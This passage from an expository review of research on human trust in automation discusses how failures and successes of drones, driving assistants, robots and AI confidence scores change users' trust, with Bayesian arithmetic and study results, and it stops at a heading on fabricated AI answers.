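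Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who had each completed 100 trials with four simulated drones. The drones flagged possible threats and were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. The researchers predicted each person's trust using the drones' successes and failures, the person's own ratings on the first ten trials and every tenth trial after that, and the other 38 people's data. The model's typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for Optimo, another existing model.

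For most participants, the best-fitting weight was larger for failures than for successes, which supports the asymmetry. The model's accurate predictions are weaker support than they seem. Guo and Yang had to adapt both rival models to use only the drones' performance, and neither rival was a version of their own model that weighted failures and successes equally. They attribute the improvement mainly to their model letting a failure move trust less once the user has a lot of experience, which a plain count of successes and failures also does.

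### Who gives failures more weight

A later experiment raises doubts about how common it is to give failures extra weight. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) fitted the same model to 130 people who did a similar drone task with a less reliable threat detector, which was right 62% to 70% of the time. The average weight was 1.64 for a success and 2.57 for a failure, which is consistent with the asymmetry.

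Individual participants differed greatly from the averages. Chung and Yang sorted them into three groups by how much they trusted the detector and how well the model predicted their ratings. The largest group, the 91 "Bayesian decision makers", had an average weight of 2.21 for a success and 1.88 for a failure, so successes counted for slightly more. The 25 "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low throughout, had weights of 0.43 for a success and 6.48 for a failure. The trust of the other 14, the "oscillators", fluctuated too much for the model to predict well. The disbelievers made up a fifth of the participants but accounted for almost half of the total weight on failures. Without them, failures would no longer count for more than successes on average.

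Most people in this experiment would still have lost more trust after a failure than they gained after a success. With the largest group's average values, the model starts trust at 64%, and one failure lowers it about one and a half times as much as one success raises it. The high starting point is enough to produce this gap.

When a detector is wrong on a third of its trials, failures may become so ordinary that people stop reacting strongly to them. If so, failures might again count for more than successes with a more accurate detector. Chung and Yang found no significant difference in the mix of the three groups between detectors that were 62% and 70% accurate, but this range is too narrow to settle the question.

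The disbelievers double-checked the detector on 78% of trials, compared with 51% in the largest group. Their scores for spotting threats were not significantly better, and they did worse at the tracking task, which they had to leave to check the detector.

### Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err

People may also judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gives the example of a driver who leaves her usual route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late. She will probably shrug off the delay if the detour was her own idea, but if her GPS suggested it, she may be reluctant to follow its advice again.

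In the first experiment, 361 people and a statistical model predicted how well business students had done, using the same information from the students' applications. Before the main task, some participants saw the results of 15 predictions by the model, some saw the results of their own, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their pay for ten more students. Choosing the model would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for choosing their own predictions.

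In four of their five experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues varied what people saw. In all four, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, including in the one where the alternative was another participant's predictions. Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both the model and the human perform, and 83% saw the model do better. Even those who saw the model do better generally chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform. This difference was not statistically significant in one experiment with 410 participants, but it was when the researchers repeated that experiment with 1,036.

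Confidence followed a similar pattern. In the first experiment, people who had seen nothing rated their confidence in the model at 3.0 out of 5, and those who had watched only the model rated it at 2.5. Seeing their own larger errors lowered people's confidence in themselves only from 2.7 to 2.5, which was not a significant change.

Some of this loss of confidence was reasonable. In the experiment with 1,036 people, participants ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers. Those who had seen no predictions expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it could manage only about 6. Those who had seen the model's results expected 15, which was closer but still much too high. Participants' expectations of themselves also fell by about half, from 17 to 8, after they had seen only their own results. On this measure, people judged the algorithm no more harshly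 than themselves. Their mistake was to bet on a human forecaster, who was even less accurate than the model.

The experiments also can't measure how much one bad prediction counts against one good one, because participants saw a series of predictions that were nearly all wrong by some amount and made their choice at the end. They do show that watching a system outperform a person can make people less willing to rely on it than if they had never seen it perform. This is hard to explain if people base their trust on how well a system has performed.

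A common explanation for harsh reactions to machine errors is that people expect automation to be nearly perfect, an expectation psychologists call the perfect automation schema. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, note that earlier research supported the schema but more recent findings contradict it. The results from the drone task also fit it poorly, because the disbelievers, who gave failures by far the greatest weight, began with lower expectations of near-perfect performance than the other two groups.

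Aversion also depends on how much control people have. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. A small adjustment leaves most of the algorithm's errors in place, so the number of errors can't be the only reason people refuse to use it.

Later reviews suggest that people have no strong general dislike of algorithms. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations, which is small by the usual conventions. They argue that consumers' resistance depends strongly on context, is changing quickly, and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. Another meta-analysis, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), covers more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. According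 to MIT Sloan's summary, its main finding is that people prefer AI when they consider it more capable than humans and the task does not call for a personal approach.

These reviews weaken the idea that people generally reject algorithms, but they do not directly test how people react to errors. They mainly compare attitudes to AI with attitudes to humans, while Dietvorst and colleagues compared people who had seen an algorithm err with people who had not. Someone may prefer an algorithm at first and still stop using it after its first bad mistake.

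## The view that an event's weight depends on what it reveals

The third view is that people weigh an event by how much it changes their picture of the system. A surprising failure therefore matters much more than a familiar one, and a surprising success can matter as much as a surprising failure. A driver who reacts strongly to one failure may be reasoning well. If the commuter's car steered towards the barrier because its camera confuses old lane markings with new ones, she has learned something about every stretch of roadworks on her route. Her hundredth quiet motorway trip taught her almost nothing, because she already expected it to go well.

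Someone who holds this view can accept the finding that trust falls further than it rises, but disagree about the cause. A large drop may be exactly right if people are reacting to what they learn from a failure, whereas people who simply hate failures will trust good systems too little.

### An unbiased learner also reacts more to failures

Take the simple count of successes and failures. Let a be the number of successes and b the number of failures counted so far, including the one of each that represents an open mind at the start. The estimate of the system's reliability is a/(a + b). One more success changes it by

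(a + 1)/(a + b + 1) − a/(a + b) = b / [(a + b)(a + b + 1)]

and one more failure changes it by

a/(a + b + 1) − a/(a + b) = −a / [(a + b)(a + b + 1)]

The denominators are the same, so a failure moves the estimate a/b times as far as a success does, or 100 times as far when a = 100 and b = 1.

This learner gives successes and failures equal weight, since each event adds one to the count. She reacts more to a failure because she expected a success. The ratio a/b is also her estimate of the odds of success, so the more confident she is of success, the more her reaction to a failure exceeds her reaction to a success. Someone who thought the system hopeless, with a = 1 and b = 100, would react 100 times as strongly to a success as to a failure.

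### Any trust that has levelled off looks asymmetric

A more general result holds however people form their trust. Suppose a system works on a share r of its uses, and a group's average trust has levelled off after long experience. The rises and falls must then cancel out:

r × (mean rise after a success) = (1 − r) × (mean fall after a failure)

Rearranging gives

(mean fall) / (mean rise) = r / (1 − r)

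The right-hand side is the odds of success. The average fall must be 4 times the average rise for a system that is 80% reliable, 9 times for one that is 90% reliable, and 99 times for one that is 99% reliable.

This calculation holds whether or not the group's trust is sensible, so an asymmetry does not by itself prove bias. Two groups might use an aid that is right 90% of the time, with one group's trust hovering around 95 out of 100 and the other's around 40. Both groups must lose nine times as much trust after a failure as they gain after a success, because otherwise their trust would drift. A researcher who measured only the size of these changes could not tell the groups apart.

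The calculation assumes that trust changes only after successes and failures, and it applies only once trust has settled, which most laboratory sessions are too short to allow. Yang and colleagues found that failures moved trust almost three times as far as successes did. To keep trust in an 80% reliable aid level, failures would have to move it four times as far.

### One failure and two hypotheses

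The simple count treats reliability as an unknown number that could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Many users probably think more crudely that a system either works or has something wrong with it. They can then learn much more from a single failure.

Suppose a sound driving assistant loses the lane once in 1,000 passes through roadworks, and a flawed one loses it once in 20. Before her first roadworks, the commuter thinks there is a 5% chance that hers is flawed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest when written in odds:

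odds after the event = odds before × (chance of the event if flawed) / (chance of the event if sound)

Before the failure, her odds that the car is flawed are 5 to 95, or 0.053. A failure is 50 times as likely in a flawed car as in a sound one, so the odds rise to 0.053 × 50 = 2.6, a probability of about 72%. After one failure, she has gone from thinking that her car is almost certainly fine to thinking that it probably isn't. The failure rate she should expect at roadworks has risen from about 1 in 290 to about 1 in 27.

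Successes are much weaker evidence, because both kinds of car usually succeed. The chance of a success is 0.95 in a flawed car and 0.999 in a sound one, so each success multiplies the odds by 0.951. To cancel one failure, she needs n successes such that

50 × 0.951^n = 1

which gives n of about 78. The failure outweighs dozens of successes here without any bias at all.

Her behaviour may change even more abruptly than her belief. Suppose she considers one swerve towards a barrier as bad as 100 comfortable passes are good. She should then use the assistant at roadworks only if its failure rate there is below about 1%, so she should leave it on until the failure and then switch it off. She would need to see about 50 clean passes before the expected rate fell back below 1%, but she won't see any with the assistant off.

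By the same arithmetic, some failures should matter little. A second failure straight after the first would raise the probability of a flaw from 72% to 99%, but the expected failure rate would rise only from 3.7% to 5.0%, because she already thought a flaw was likely. If mud on the camera would make a sound car fail as often as a flawed one, a failure with a muddy camera should not change her estimate of which kind she has. A long record of success can also reduce the effect of a failure. After 100 clean passes through roadworks, the probability of a flaw would be down to 0.03%, and a failure would raise it only to 1.7%. Good trips elsewhere would not have this effect if the flaw appears only at roadworks.

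### When correct answers move trust more than errors

If people respond to information and not to failure as such, successes should sometimes change their trust more than failures do. Li and Steyvers (2026) found such a case in *Learning to Trust*, which studied how 200 people learned to interpret an AI's confidence score, the percentage it displays as the chance that its answer is right.

On each of 50 trials, a participant watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw the AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence. She judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out whether she was correct. Each correct judgement earned her one cent. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so she could do well only by learning what the confidence scores meant.

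The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but the scores meant something different in each:

- In the standard group, the AI was usually right when its confidence was above 50% and wrong when it was below.
- In the overconfident group, the dividing line was about 75%, so an answer with 50% confidence was almost always wrong.
- In the underconfident group, the line was about 25%, so an answer with 50% confidence was almost always right.
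- In the reverse group, low confidence meant that the AI was probably right and high confidence that it was probably wrong.

People learned quickly. Between the first ten trials and the last ten, accuracy rose from 62% to 86% in the standard group, from 55% to 87% in the overconfident group and from 62% to 88% in the underconfident group. The reverse group started at 42% and reached only 69%.

To describe how they learned, Li and Steyvers fitted this model:

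log[v/(1 − v)] = b + w × log[c/(1 − c)]

- c is the AI's stated confidence.
- v is the participant's own estimate of the chance that the AI is right.
- b is her baseline trust. At a stated confidence of 50% the last term is zero, so her estimate depends on b alone.
- w is her sensitivity to the confidence score. It is negative if she thinks high confidence is a bad sign.

After each trial, baseline trust changes by

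α × (g − v)

where g is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is a learning rate. This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists first developed to explain conditioning. Sensitivity changes by a similar rule, with its own learning rates and an extra factor for how far the stated confidence was from 50%.

The term g − v measures surprise. If a participant thinks an answer is 90% likely to be right, an error surprises her nine times as much as a success, and moves her baseline trust nine times as far even if the learning rate α is the same for both. Li and Steyvers let α differ between right and wrong answers, so the two rates measure any extra weight that surprise doesn't explain. This makes them a better test of bias than the raw size of the changes in trust.

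The learning rate for baseline trust was higher after errors than after correct answers in the overconfident group (0.46 versus 0.29), but lower in the underconfident group (0.14 versus 0.51). The two rates were closer to equal in the standard and reverse groups.

For example, someone in the overconfident group would typically start by giving the AI a 65% chance of being right when it reported 50% confidence. Her estimate would fall to 58% if the AI was wrong and rise to 67% if it was right. Someone in the underconfident group would start at 64%, and her estimate would fall only to 62% after an error but rise to 68% after a correct answer.

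Li and Steyvers conclude that people learn most from the outcomes that best reveal how the AI's confidence relates to its accuracy. This fits both groups, because overconfidence shows when the AI is wrong despite fairly high stated confidence, and underconfidence shows when it is right despite low stated confidence. A general tendency to punish mistakes would not easily explain the reversal between the groups.

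The experiment supports the proposed mechanism, but with some caveats. The learning rates for sensitivity had the opposite pattern, with 0.05 after errors and 0.55 after correct answers in the overconfident group, so the full effect of an error depends on both parts of the model. Li and Steyvers also report no comparison with a simpler version that uses the same rate for right and wrong answers, so it is unclear how much the separate rates improve the fit. And the experiment doesn't test the mechanism on rare events, because its AI erred on half its trials, far more often than a driving assistant that errs on one trip in a hundred.

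The reverse group also shows that people do not always learn well from surprises. In this group, 44% of participants never learned to interpret the scores, compared with less than 15% in each of the others. These participants' judgements were no more than 60% accurate in the last 20 trials. Like the participants who succeeded, they began by assuming that high confidence was a good sign, but they mostly failed to use the repeated evidence against that assumption. Their learning rate for sensitivity after an error was only 0.015, compared with 0.50 among those who succeeded.

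### Failures that people expected

If surprise is what matters, the same failure should reduce trust in a system when the user did not expect it, but only slightly when she did. Beggiato and Krems (2013) tested this in *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, using the simulator experiment also described in *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*. Trust rose among correctly informed drivers and fell among those given an idealised description that left out the system's problems.

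A third group read a description that warned of problems that never occurred. These drivers began with less trust than the correctly informed group, but their trust then grew in the same way, so the extra warnings did not do the lasting damage that missing warnings did.

The drivers also did a visual task throughout each drive, and the researchers treated slower work on it as a sign that a driver was watching for trouble. Correctly informed drivers worked more slowly on the task when a situation arose that the system might not handle. Drivers given the idealised description did so only after they had encountered such a situation, but they then slowed down on the task in the same places on later drives.

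This last result is hard to explain on this view. By the second drive, the drivers with the idealised description had learned where the system would fail, and their mental models were moving towards the correct one. Later failures should have surprised them less, so their trust should have stopped falling, but it kept falling over the three drives, which took place within six weeks. They may have reasonably concluded that the description was unreliable and wondered what else it had left out. They may also just have resented being misled. Each group had only 17 drivers, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

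Explaining in advance why a system might fail has a similar effect to listing its limits. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003) describes three studies in which university students looked at slides of terrain and decided, with help from an automated aid, whether a camouflaged soldier was present. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had told them why the aid might err.

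An explanation can reasonably make a failure less alarming by suggesting that the cause is known and limited. But in these studies the explanation increased trust and reliance even when the aid did not deserve them. Knowing that bushes confuse a detector helps only people who can tell which pictures contain a confusing bush. Anyone who can't would be wrong to trust the detector more, because it is as unreliable as before.

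### A surprise that was not yet a failure

Most failures are both unwelcome and unexpected, so it is hard to tell which property lowers trust. In *The Journey or the Destination*, Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) separated the two properties by having a robot do something unexpected before anyone could know whether it was a mistake.

Eighty-two people took part in a virtual military mission in which a four-legged robot was supposed to lead them quickly and safely to a helicopter supply drop. In a training mission, the robot followed the planned route over a bridge. In the real mission, it left the route because the river had dried up and it could cross the riverbed. Participants could not see the river at that point. The robot told half of them that it had found a faster route and explained why, but said nothing to the other half. At the end, some participants read that they had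 arrived two minutes early, and others read that quicksand had blocked the way and the mission had failed.

Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness on a seven-point scale before the detour, just after it, shortly before the outcome and after the outcome. The detour lowered their ratings only when the robot didn't explain it. Just after the detour, participants rated the robot that had explained itself 1.2 points higher than the one that hadn't. They didn't yet know how the mission would end, so the drop can't have been a reaction to a bad result.

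The mission's outcome then had a large, separate effect. Participants who had succeeded rated the robot 1.6 points higher after the mission than those who had failed. An explanation had protected trust against the surprise, and Kox and colleagues expected it to reduce the effect of a failed mission too, but they found no sign that it did.

The silent detour was surprising, but it also gave participants real evidence for trusting the robot less. The researchers had told them that it was crucial to follow the plan, which the team had coordinated with the helicopter pilot, and a robot that abandons such a plan without a word may well be malfunctioning. The explaining robot was also the only one that spoke, and people may simply prefer a robot that talks. Kox and colleagues reply that its routine announcements made no difference during training, when everything went to plan.

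### Mistakes on easy tasks

People also judge a mistake by how easy they find the task. In two experiments, researchers gave people an automated aid for spotting targets and varied whether it erred on easy trials or only on difficult ones. People who had seen it fail on easy trials trusted it less on the difficult ones, disagreed with it more often, and performed worse overall as a result. Missed targets and false alarms had similar effects.

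The participants seem to have reasoned that an aid that can't do the easy cases can't do the hard ones either. That is a sensible inference about a person, since a student who gets 7 + 5 wrong is unlikely to be good at calculus. It is less safe for a machine, because what is hard for a machine may have little to do with what is hard for people. Anthis, Cha and colleagues, in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, describe the abilities of AI as a "jagged frontier", because AI systems fail at some tasks that people find easy and succeed at some that people find hard. A user who judges an AI system as she would a human colleague can therefore overreact to a mistake on an easy task, even though she is following a rule that usually works for people.

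Salience could also explain part of the result. Anyone can see that the aid has missed a target in plain view, but the user may never realise that it was wrong about one that is hard to spot. Errors on easy targets may lower trust more because people are more certain that they are errors.

### The same failure again, or a new one

A robot that keeps dropping things probably has a faulty gripper. If it drops something, then freezes, then puts a piece in the wrong place, the fault could be anywhere. A series of different failures should therefore reveal a wider problem than a series of identical ones, and reduce trust more.

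*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) tested this with 54 people, who each solved six tangram puzzles with a one-armed robot. The first puzzle went smoothly, and the robot failed once in each of the second, fourth and sixth. It either froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, put a triangle where a parallelogram belonged, or closed its gripper on nothing and carried on as if it were holding a piece. The robot made the same mistake all three times for 18 participants and made each mistake once for the other 36.

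Average trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 on a seven-point scale after the first failure. After that, varied failures reduced trust more on average than repeated ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.36). Tabatabaei and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that repeated failures led to smaller losses of trust. Participants did rate the robot as less intelligent when its second failure differed from its first, but this difference had disappeared by the third failure.

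The experiment was small, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. The researchers had also warned participants that the robot might make minor errors, which would have made the failures less surprising. Trust ratings fell by about a point after the first failure and then stayed roughly level, much as they would if the first failure had revealed most of what there was to learn. But trust may instead have recovered during each trouble-free puzzle and fallen again at the next failure. Participants rated the robot only after the first puzzle and after the puzzles with failures, so their ratings can't distinguish between these explanations.

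The type of failure mattered more than variety. Participants considered misplacing a piece or failing to grasp it more severe than freezing, and both mistakes lowered trust more. After these two mistakes, trust was higher when the robot acknowledged that something had gone wrong. A vague apology with a request for help worked about as well as a precise explanation followed by a repair. This is evidence against the view that explanations restore trust by identifying the cause, since the vague apology didn't identify one. The apology did give participants useful information, because it showed that the robot could tell when it had made a mistake. Some participants whose robot had said nothing were unsure whether they were supposed to step in.

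In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, Harris, Capiola and colleagues found another case where the meaning of an error mattered less than one might expect. They showed 130 people a model that sorted pictures into cats and dogs and marked its uncertain answers with a yellow border. In each of five rounds, it got 5 of 15 pictures wrong, all with yellow borders. Half the participants saw it get pictures of cats and dogs wrong, while the rest saw it fail on squirrels and other small mammals, which it had never learned to recognise.

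Calling a squirrel a cat is weak evidence of how well a model can tell cats from dogs, so the errors on other animals should have done less harm to trust. Participants who saw those errors rated their understanding of how the model worked higher, at 3.18 out of 5 compared with 2.85. But they did not rate its performance significantly higher, and were no more willing to rely on it. The yellow borders may explain this, because they made both kinds of error unsurprising. Many people may also just have noticed that a third of the answers were wrong. Several participants checked every picture, including those the model was sure about. One had worked out that only the uncertain answers were wrong, but still didn't trust the model enough to leave the others unchecked.

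### What would still count as bias

The evidence that surprise matters is good. The same failures raised or lowered drivers' trust in adaptive cruise control depending on what the drivers had read, and people trusted a robot less after it silently took a detour, even though it had not yet failed at anything. Neither result fits the idea that trust depends simply on the number of failures or falls by a fixed amount after each one. But the experiments with the tangram robot and the pictures of cats and dogs suggest that people don't draw fine distinctions between failures, at least in a short session with little at stake.

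This view doesn't show that people's reactions are the right size, because almost any reaction looks reasonable given a suitable starting belief. In the example with two hypotheses, a driver who began with a 5% suspicion of a flaw should end up at 72% after one failure. If she had begun at 0.1%, she should end up at about 5%, and if she had begun at 20%, at 93%. The same swerve could therefore justify anything from doing nothing to taking the car to the dealer. A researcher who doesn't know what a participant believed beforehand can't say that the participant overreacted.

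Some reactions would be biased whatever reasonable belief the user started with. One is trust that stays well below a system's reliability after long use, when the user has seen the results and the system hasn't changed. The size of individual jumps can't show this bias, because it lies in the level where trust settles. Guo and Yang's model predicts this kind of permanent undertrust for people who give failures extra weight.

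Reacting to something that carries no information about the system would also be a bias. Outcome bias is an example, because an aid's bad advice is equally bad whether or not the user follows it. The outcome of the robot's detour does carry information, because quicksand in the riverbed is evidence that the robot had misjudged the route. The clearest bias in these experiments was towards too much trust, when students relied more on a poor aid after hearing why it might fail.

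Researchers could test this directly by asking people, before they use a system, how often they think a sound version and a faulty version would fail, and how likely theirs is to be faulty. They could then use Bayes' rule to calculate how far each person's trust should drop after a failure, and compare that with the actual drop. They would need to measure trust as a probability, because Bayes' rule can't be used to judge whether a fall from 6 to 5 on a seven-point scale is too large. Preferably, they would also pay people for accurate forecasts. If trust fell further after failures than people's stated beliefs implied, and did not also rise too far after successes, the researchers could fairly conclude that people gave failures too much weight.

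## The view that the range of situations matters more than hours of use

On the fourth view, the most important fact about the commuter's hundred good trips is that none passed through roadworks. Her knowledge of her assistant depends on how many kinds of situation she has seen it handle, and more hours in a familiar one add little.

### Counting situations instead of kilometres

In *Trust in automated vehicles*, Walker and colleagues argue that researchers should measure a driver's experience by "the number of mutually exclusive situations" in which she can assess the car's behaviour, instead of by time or distance. Before relying on the car, a driver has to judge whether it can cope with the road ahead, and she does this using a mental model built from the situations she has met. If she has only seen the car hold its lane through wide motorway curves, her model covers little else, and she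 is still inexperienced after hundreds of them. A tight curve could teach her that the car holds its lane only under certain conditions.

A situation counts only if the driver can see what the car does in it. Someone who watches a film during a snowstorm gains hardly any experience of how the car handles snow. Malfunctions count too, including those the driver recovers from by taking control, because she learns that the car can fail and that she can cope when it does.

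This view is mainly about how much drivers know, and they do not necessarily trust the car less in unfamiliar situations. For example, a driver who has used it only on motorways may trust it everywhere. Walker and colleagues consider it essential for safety that drivers' mental models allow for new and unexpected situations.

They also write that unexpected, rare situations "may have a stronger and more lasting impact on trust" than frequent ones. They offer this as a hypothesis, without data, and say the effect of rare situations needs more research. A stronger impact fits their argument well, because a rare situation is usually new to the driver and so adds something to her mental model, while another quiet motorway trip does not. It is less obvious that the impact would last longer. Her opinion of the car in snow might last for years because she meets no second snowstorm to correct it.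 It might also fade, just as the drivers in Beggiato and colleagues' road study forgot limits that they had read about but never encountered.

### A thousand trips on one road, or a hundred on each of ten

Suppose two drivers have each made 1,000 trips without a failure. One made all of hers on clear motorway, while the other made 100 in each of ten types of situation, including clear motorway. On the view that range matters more than hours of use, the second driver knows more about the system.

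If the system fails with probability p on each trip, the chance of n trips without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and statisticians call this the rule of three. The table lists the upper bound for each driver, which is 100% for a driver with no evidence.

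| Failure rate in question | Motorway driver | All-round driver |
|---|---|---|
| On clear motorway | 0.3% | 3% |
| In any one of the other nine situation types | 100% | 3% |
| Averaged over an even mix of all ten | 90% | 0.3% |

The motorway driver is ten times better informed about the motorway, which is all that matters if she never leaves it. If a share q of her future trips are elsewhere, her upper bound becomes 0.3% × (1 − q) + 100% × q. This passes the other driver's 3% when q is about 2.7%, so she becomes the worse informed of the two if about one trip in 37 is away from the motorway.

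That calculation assumes she knows nothing about the other nine types, which is too harsh. A car that brakes well on a motorway probably brakes quite well on other roads. If she knew the car was at most ten times as likely to fail elsewhere as on the motorway, her upper bound elsewhere would also be 3%, and she would know as much about those situations as someone who had tried each of them 100 times. The value of variety therefore depends on how far experience in one situation carries over to another.

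The number of situations a driver has met is also not enough to measure experience, because hours of use within each type of situation still matter. A driver who has met 1,000 types of situation once each, without a failure, can be 95% confident only that the failure rate in any one of them is below 95%, which is close to no information. If a flaw makes the assistant lose its lane on one in 20 passes through roadworks, a single pass has a 5% chance of revealing it, and a driver needs 59 passes for a 95% chance.

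### Sunshine and rain in a simulator

People trust and use automation differently in different conditions. Ebinger and colleagues had 40 people take two simulated motorway drives with a Level 3 system and let them watch YouTube on a tablet during the drives. On the first drive, the weather was sunny and the system was highly reliable. On the second, there was heavy rain and poor visibility, and the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times. The researchers also told participants that half their pay depended on their performance in the second drive, though everyone received the full amount afterwards. Participants were asked to rate their trust eight times per drive.

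| Average per driver | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Number of times the driver took over | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of viewing time spent on the tablet | 42% | 27% |

Drivers in the high-risk drive trusted the system less, took over more often and watched the road more. The differences were large. The researchers had told participants nothing about the system's limits, so drivers had to work out for themselves that they needed to be more careful.

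The rain, the swerves and the money all changed together, which weakens the experiment as evidence about types of situation. A driver whose trust fell because of the swerves was reacting to how the system performed, which the record view also predicts. Everyone also took the low-risk drive first. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this order worked against their result, since trust usually grows with use. But they told participants that each drive used a different version of the system, and some may have concluded that the second version was worse.

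### Motorways, country roads and busy traffic

Differences on real roads are smaller. Halama, Thüring and Brandenburg (2023), in *The Effects of Type of Road and Driver Personality*, had 38 people drive a Tesla Model S around a 24 km course north of Berlin, switching the Level 2 automation on and off as they liked. Drivers used automated steering and speed control together in 76% of the observed two-minute intervals on the motorway and 63% of those on rural roads. They used no automation in 5% of the motorway intervals and 13% of the rural ones. The type of road also affected drivers' ratings of their trust in the system, but accounted for only about 2% of the variation.

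None of these drivers had used a Level 2 car before, apart from about five minutes of practice, so they can hardly have learned from experience that the car was less dependable on rural roads. They more likely relied on what the researchers had told them about its limits, or on general knowledge about poorly marked lanes. Halama and colleagues also point out that two experimenters sat in the car throughout, which probably made the drivers more cautious.

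A Dutch study suggests that some of these differences concern the road rather than the car. In *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation* (Stapel, Gentner and Happee, 2022), 30 people drove a Toyota Corolla on a quiet motorway, a busy one and a narrow, winding road. Every 40 seconds, an experimenter asked how much they trusted the situation and, if the automation was on, how much they trusted the automation. Trust in the situation was slightly higher on the quiet motorway (84.9%) than on the busy one (82.1%), but trust in the automation did not differ significantly between roads. A driver may feel less safe in heavy traffic without trusting the car any less, so a researcher who asks only one question could mistake unease about the traffic for distrust of the car.

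Experience made little difference in this study either. Eighteen of the drivers had used adaptive cruise control before, and their trust did not differ significantly from that of the other twelve. The drive itself did not significantly change either group's trust. Because the newcomers had just driven on three kinds of road, these results are hard to reconcile with the view that range matters, but they are equally hard to reconcile with the view that hours matter. Stapel and colleagues suggest that an hour may have been too short, or that the car behaved much as people expected.

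### Easy situations teach little

Simply counting situations gives an easy one the same weight as a hard one. Ekman, Johansson and colleagues (2021), in *Trust in what?*, studied seven everyday traffic situations on a closed test track in Sweden. Eighteen people rode in a Volvo they believed was self-driving. A test driver in the back seat, introduced as a technician, controlled the car. The driver drove cautiously on one run and more aggressively on the other. Participants rated their trust after each situation, and after each run they drew a curve of how it had changed.

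The participants felt most at risk when the car overtook another vehicle without a clear view of the road ahead, and neither driving style could make up for that. Their trust also depended on how the car behaved around other people. When it passed a cyclist, many trusted the cautious style more because the car pulled out early and left more room. But when the car waited at an automatic barrier or passed an oncoming vehicle, its driving style seemed to matter little, and nobody marked the barrier on their curve.

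Ekman and colleagues conclude that people learn little about a car's limits from easy situations, because these don't push the car towards its limits. Someone who meets only easy situations may therefore trust the car too much. The evidence is not entirely consistent, since participants' immediate ratings at the barrier differed slightly between the two styles. The conclusion is still plausible, and it implies that a driver could learn less from ten more easy situations than from one difficult overtaking manoeuvre.

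### Situations the driver has never met

In an earlier study, *Changes in Trust after Driving Level 2 Automated Cars* (2018), Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues measured how a varied drive changed trust among 106 employees of the Dutch ministry responsible for roads. Each drove a Level 2 car for about 20 minutes on motorway, urban and rural roads, and also rode as a passenger. Before the drive, just after it and two weeks later, they used a five-point scale to rate how much they trusted such a car to handle each of twelve situations without their help. The table lists the seven situations in which trust changed significantly straight after the drive.

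| Situation | Did drivers meet it? | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary motorway traffic | Yes | 4.21 | 4.62 | 4.43 |
| Car in front brakes hard | Yes | 3.49 | 4.04 | 3.87 |
| Curve on the motorway | Most did | 3.63 | 2.81 | 2.52 |
| Lane ends and the car must merge | Not reported | 2.93 | 2.23 | 2.24 |
| Heavy rain | No | 2.96 | 2.57 | 2.71 |
| Deer crosses the motorway | No | 2.69 | 2.20 | 2.08 |
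| Motorway at night | No | 3.61 | 3.28 | 3.26 |

The same 20 minutes raised trust in some situations and lowered it in others. Average trust across all twelve situations fell only from 3.29 to 3.10, so an overall score would have hidden most of these changes. This is good evidence that trust depends on the situation and not just on the car, a pattern that is hard to describe in terms of hours alone.

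The last three rows count against the claim that a driver's mental model covers only situations the driver has met. No driver encountered rain, a deer or darkness on the drive, yet trust fell for all three. Drivers may have generalised sensibly from what they did see. Someone who sees the car stray out of its lane in a tight curve could infer that it is poor at staying in lane, and expect it to do worse when rain hides the markings. Walker and colleagues favour this kind of explanation and conclude that experience improves judgement even about unfamiliar situations.

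A simpler possibility is that participants learned the car might not cope with deer from what they were told, not from driving. The sessions began with a presentation about partial automation, and an expert in the passenger seat explained the car's functions throughout. The study had no group that heard the explanations without driving, so it can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of driving. It also had no figures for how often the cars failed in each situation, so although the changes went in a sensible direction, nobody knows whether they went far enough.

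Research on robots gives more direct evidence that people generalise. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), participants saw a robot succeed or fail at certain tasks and reported how much they trusted it with others. Their trust changed more for tasks they considered similar to the ones they had seen. Success affected trust more for tasks that seemed easier, and failure appeared to affect it more for harder ones, though this second result was not statistically significant. A general questionnaire about trust in the robot missed much of the variation between tasks.

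If people generalise from each experience to similar situations, varied experience helps because the user learns about a wider range of situations. A user who takes twenty trips on similar motorways learns about only a small range.

### Fabricated answers from AI models

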